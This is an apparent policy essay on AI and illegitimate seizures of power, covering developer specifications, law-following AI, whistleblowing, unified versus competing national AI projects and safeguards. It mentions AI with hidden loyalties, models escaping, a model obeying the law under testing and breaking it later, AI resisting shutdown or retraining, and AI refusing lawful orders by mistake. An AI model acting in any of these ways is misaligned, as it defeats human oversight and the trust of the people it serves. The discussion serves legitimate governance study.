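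The two approaches could lead to different results when a power grab is legal. Suppose a governing party had the votes to postpone elections indefinitely and wanted help drafting the bill. A model that checked only for illegality might help, whereas Claude should consider whether voters could ever remove the government again. OpenAI's red line on civic participation also points towards refusal, so the companies may differ more in method than in aim.

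OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company does not want its models to decide for themselves which instructions are good for society. This caution is reasonable because a model can be wrong or gullible, and every copy might make the same mistake. But a clever person trying to take power would look for lawful methods first, so a specification that doesn't cover legitimacy leaves a large gap.

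Neither document does much to restrain the company that wrote it. Each developer can rewrite its rules or train a different model without them, and Anthropic's constitution does not fully cover some of the company's specialised models. In *The Code Is Not the Law*, Klaassen and Schroeder (2026) object that calling such a document a constitution can obscure who has the power to shape the AI's behaviour. They have a point, because courts can enforce a national constitution against the government, but nobody outside Anthropic has the job of enforcing Claude's constitution against Anthropic.

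### AI that puts the law before its boss

Legislators could write the most important rules themselves. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law should require AI agents to refuse illegal orders, at least in government. Such an agent would serve its boss loyally, but only within the law. The paper contrasts it with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would get its boss into trouble.

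O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prisoner who needs a daily medicine to prevent permanent damage to their eyesight. To punish the prisoner for an insult, the warden forges a doctor's note that stops the treatment. The prisoner can sue a human warden under a federal civil rights law. But that law applies only to a "person", and an AI warden isn't one. If the state is also immune from the claim, the prisoner may get no remedy. They would therefore place legal duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights. A government agency would have to show that an AI agent follows the law before using it in a sensitive job. Courts could also cancel official decisions made by an AI henchman.

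They do not insist that an AI obey every law perfectly, because respecting the constitution and the criminal law matters far more than never jaywalking. They also accept that an AI may sometimes have to act when the law is unclear.

Human officials protect the public by reporting abuses as well as by refusing to take part in them. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) notes that insiders exposed the My Lai massacre and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, whereas agencies will build their AI to keep secrets. AI could also act before a court had time to intervene. The paper asks whether government AI could report abuses to Congress automatically. Forethought wants AI systems to alert independent outsiders if somebody asks for help with a coup. Anthropic wants Claude to all but rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without permission, because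 it does not yet trust Claude's judgement enough. Reports to a designated committee would be a sensible compromise, since people could check each report before acting on it.

#### Who decides what the law means?

An AI has to recognise an unlawful order to refuse it. If it relied entirely on its own reading of the law, it might reach a conclusion that no lawyer shares and act on it in every government office at once. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the AI to predict how a court would rule, much as Bajgar and Horenovsky proposed for human rights. The prediction would have to ignore improper influences, so that the AI does not treat a crime as lawful because it expects to bribe the judge or get a presidential pardon.

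Relying on courts would make judges more powerful. If one district judge could change how every government AI interpreted the law, people would put that judge under intense pressure, and even an honest mistake would affect all of those systems. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a panel of judges, chosen at random from around the country, should hear these cases first. Forethought warns that an AI trained to defer completely to any committee would let that committee stage a coup. If a supreme court announced that it was taking over the government and the army, soldiers would probably ignore it, and AI systems should be able to do the same.

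Many legal questions that arise inside a government also never reach a court. In the United States, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel usually answers them, and its opinions bind the executive branch. In 2002 the office advised that interrogators could use waterboarding without breaking the law against torture. It withdrew its main opinion on torture two years later. An AI that treated the office's opinions as final would have had no reason to refuse to help with the waterboarding.

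O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether the office needs reform, so that biased opinions cannot authorise harmful uses of AI. A harder question, which O'Keefe also raised in *Law-Following AI*, is whether Congress may require the president's AI to reject the president's interpretation of the law. Neither article answers it. The law could let executive opinions make an AI more cautious but never less cautious, at least when an order involves force against citizens or interference with courts, elections or the legislature. The AI would wait for a court's approval before following such orders. A president would probably call this unconstitutional, and American judges might agree.

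#### What if the ruler changes the law?

A ruler who controls the legislature can make an unlawful order lawful. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. The government had already arrested communist members or driven them into hiding, and stormtroopers stood in the chamber during the vote. An AI that checked only whether the act had passed would have obeyed Hitler from then on. An AI with a standard of legitimacy like Anthropic's might also have considered the presence of the stormtroopers.

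Letting an AI decide which statutes to follow is uncomfortable, because most disputed laws are nothing like the Enabling Act. A narrower rule would give the AI less discretion. For example, government AI could disregard any change to term limits, election dates or the powers of the courts until voters had had a chance to replace the legislature that made it. Sweden has a similar rule for its constitution, which parliament can normally amend only by voting twice with an election in between.

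Legislators also need to fill gaps in current law. Forethought points out that some acts that would help someone seize power, such as giving an AI system a hidden loyalty, may not be illegal. A law-following AI would not object to these acts until a legislature banned them.

All of this depends on developers being able to build AI that keeps obeying the law. Hernandez Delgado (2025) argues in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that alignment research undermines this assumption. A model might obey the law during testing and break it later, so agencies would have to keep checking their AI after they deploy it.

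### One project or several?

Some Americans, including a congressional commission, have called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI. A single national project could spend more on safety because it would have no domestic competitors to beat. It could also guard its models more closely, both to keep out foreign spies and to keep the models from escaping.

Forethought accepts these advantages but argues that a single project would make a coup more likely. Nobody outside the project would know enough to check its models for hidden loyalties, and the project could not reliably use its own AI to check them, since that AI might be disloyal too. The project would also be a single point of failure for the army and the government. If there were several developers at a similar level, their systems could monitor one another, and competition would give them a commercial reason to let customers use their best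 models.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each of five competing projects has an independent 2% chance of losing control of its AI. The chance that at least one of them does is about 9.6%. If merging them into one well-guarded project cut that chance to 1%, the risk would fall by about 8.6 percentage points. Assuming that losing control and a lasting seizure of power are equally bad, merging would still be a mistake if it raised the chance of such a seizure by more than that. Nobody has reliable figures for either risk.

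Governments may be able to get much of the safety benefit of merging AI developers while keeping them separate. If every developer had to obey the same limits, and inspectors could check that they did, there would be less pressure to race, and rivals could still examine one another's models. This seems better than merging them as long as the limits hold. But having several companies protects people only if none gets far ahead, and an intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one.

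Forethought advises against a central project unless other risks make it necessary. If a government creates one, Forethought wants legislators, courts and ideally allied countries to oversee it. It also wants several companies to sell access to the project's models, and senior officials inside the project to be able to check one another. These conditions would be much easier to set at the start, because whoever ran a successful project would soon be in a strong position to refuse them.

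### Would the safeguards hold?

A leader who wanted to take power would try to remove the safeguards first. Forethought accepts this but still expects safeguards to help. Some cannot be changed without another party's consent, such as those written into a contract between a government and an AI company. Others would be hard to abolish on grounds of efficiency if they barely reduced it. And many people who would seize power if they had the chance would not spend years creating that chance. Leaders may also accept safeguards now, while none of them knows who would gain from a coup.

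Contracts may be a weaker safeguard than Forethought hoped. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. A government that can punish one supplier and turn to another has a lot of influence over its contract terms. It would have less influence if a law imposed the same terms on every supplier.

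Developers have good reasons to keep their own rules easy to change. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that it is obviously too early to make Claude's constitution hard to amend, since it is a second draft at best and circumstances will change rapidly. His argument holds for most of the document. But a company could require public notice, a delay and an outsider's consent only for changes that weaken the few clauses about seizing power.

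A leader can use fear of a coup as an excuse to carry one out. Yoon claimed to be protecting South Korea's democracy from "anti-state forces". A president could similarly accuse an AI company's chief executive of plotting to take power, and seize the company's models. Even if the accusation were true, whoever raises the alarm should not get control of the AI. An emergency order could freeze a suspect system but should not transfer it to anybody else. Like any other stop order, it should expire unless a court renews it.

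Building machines that can disobey people could also weaken human control. A military AI might refuse a lawful order by mistake, or because an enemy had fed it false evidence of a crime. Anthropic's constitution deals with part of this problem by separating refusal from resistance, so that humans keep the final say over whether the AI runs. Claude may decline to help, even when Anthropic asks, but it should not lie, sabotage work or try to escape to stop people from shutting it down or retraining it.

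A plotter could retrain an AI that had refused an order and make it obey. To keep the AI correctable but hard to misuse, any retraining should require the agreement of several people, who should not all answer to the person whose order the AI refused.
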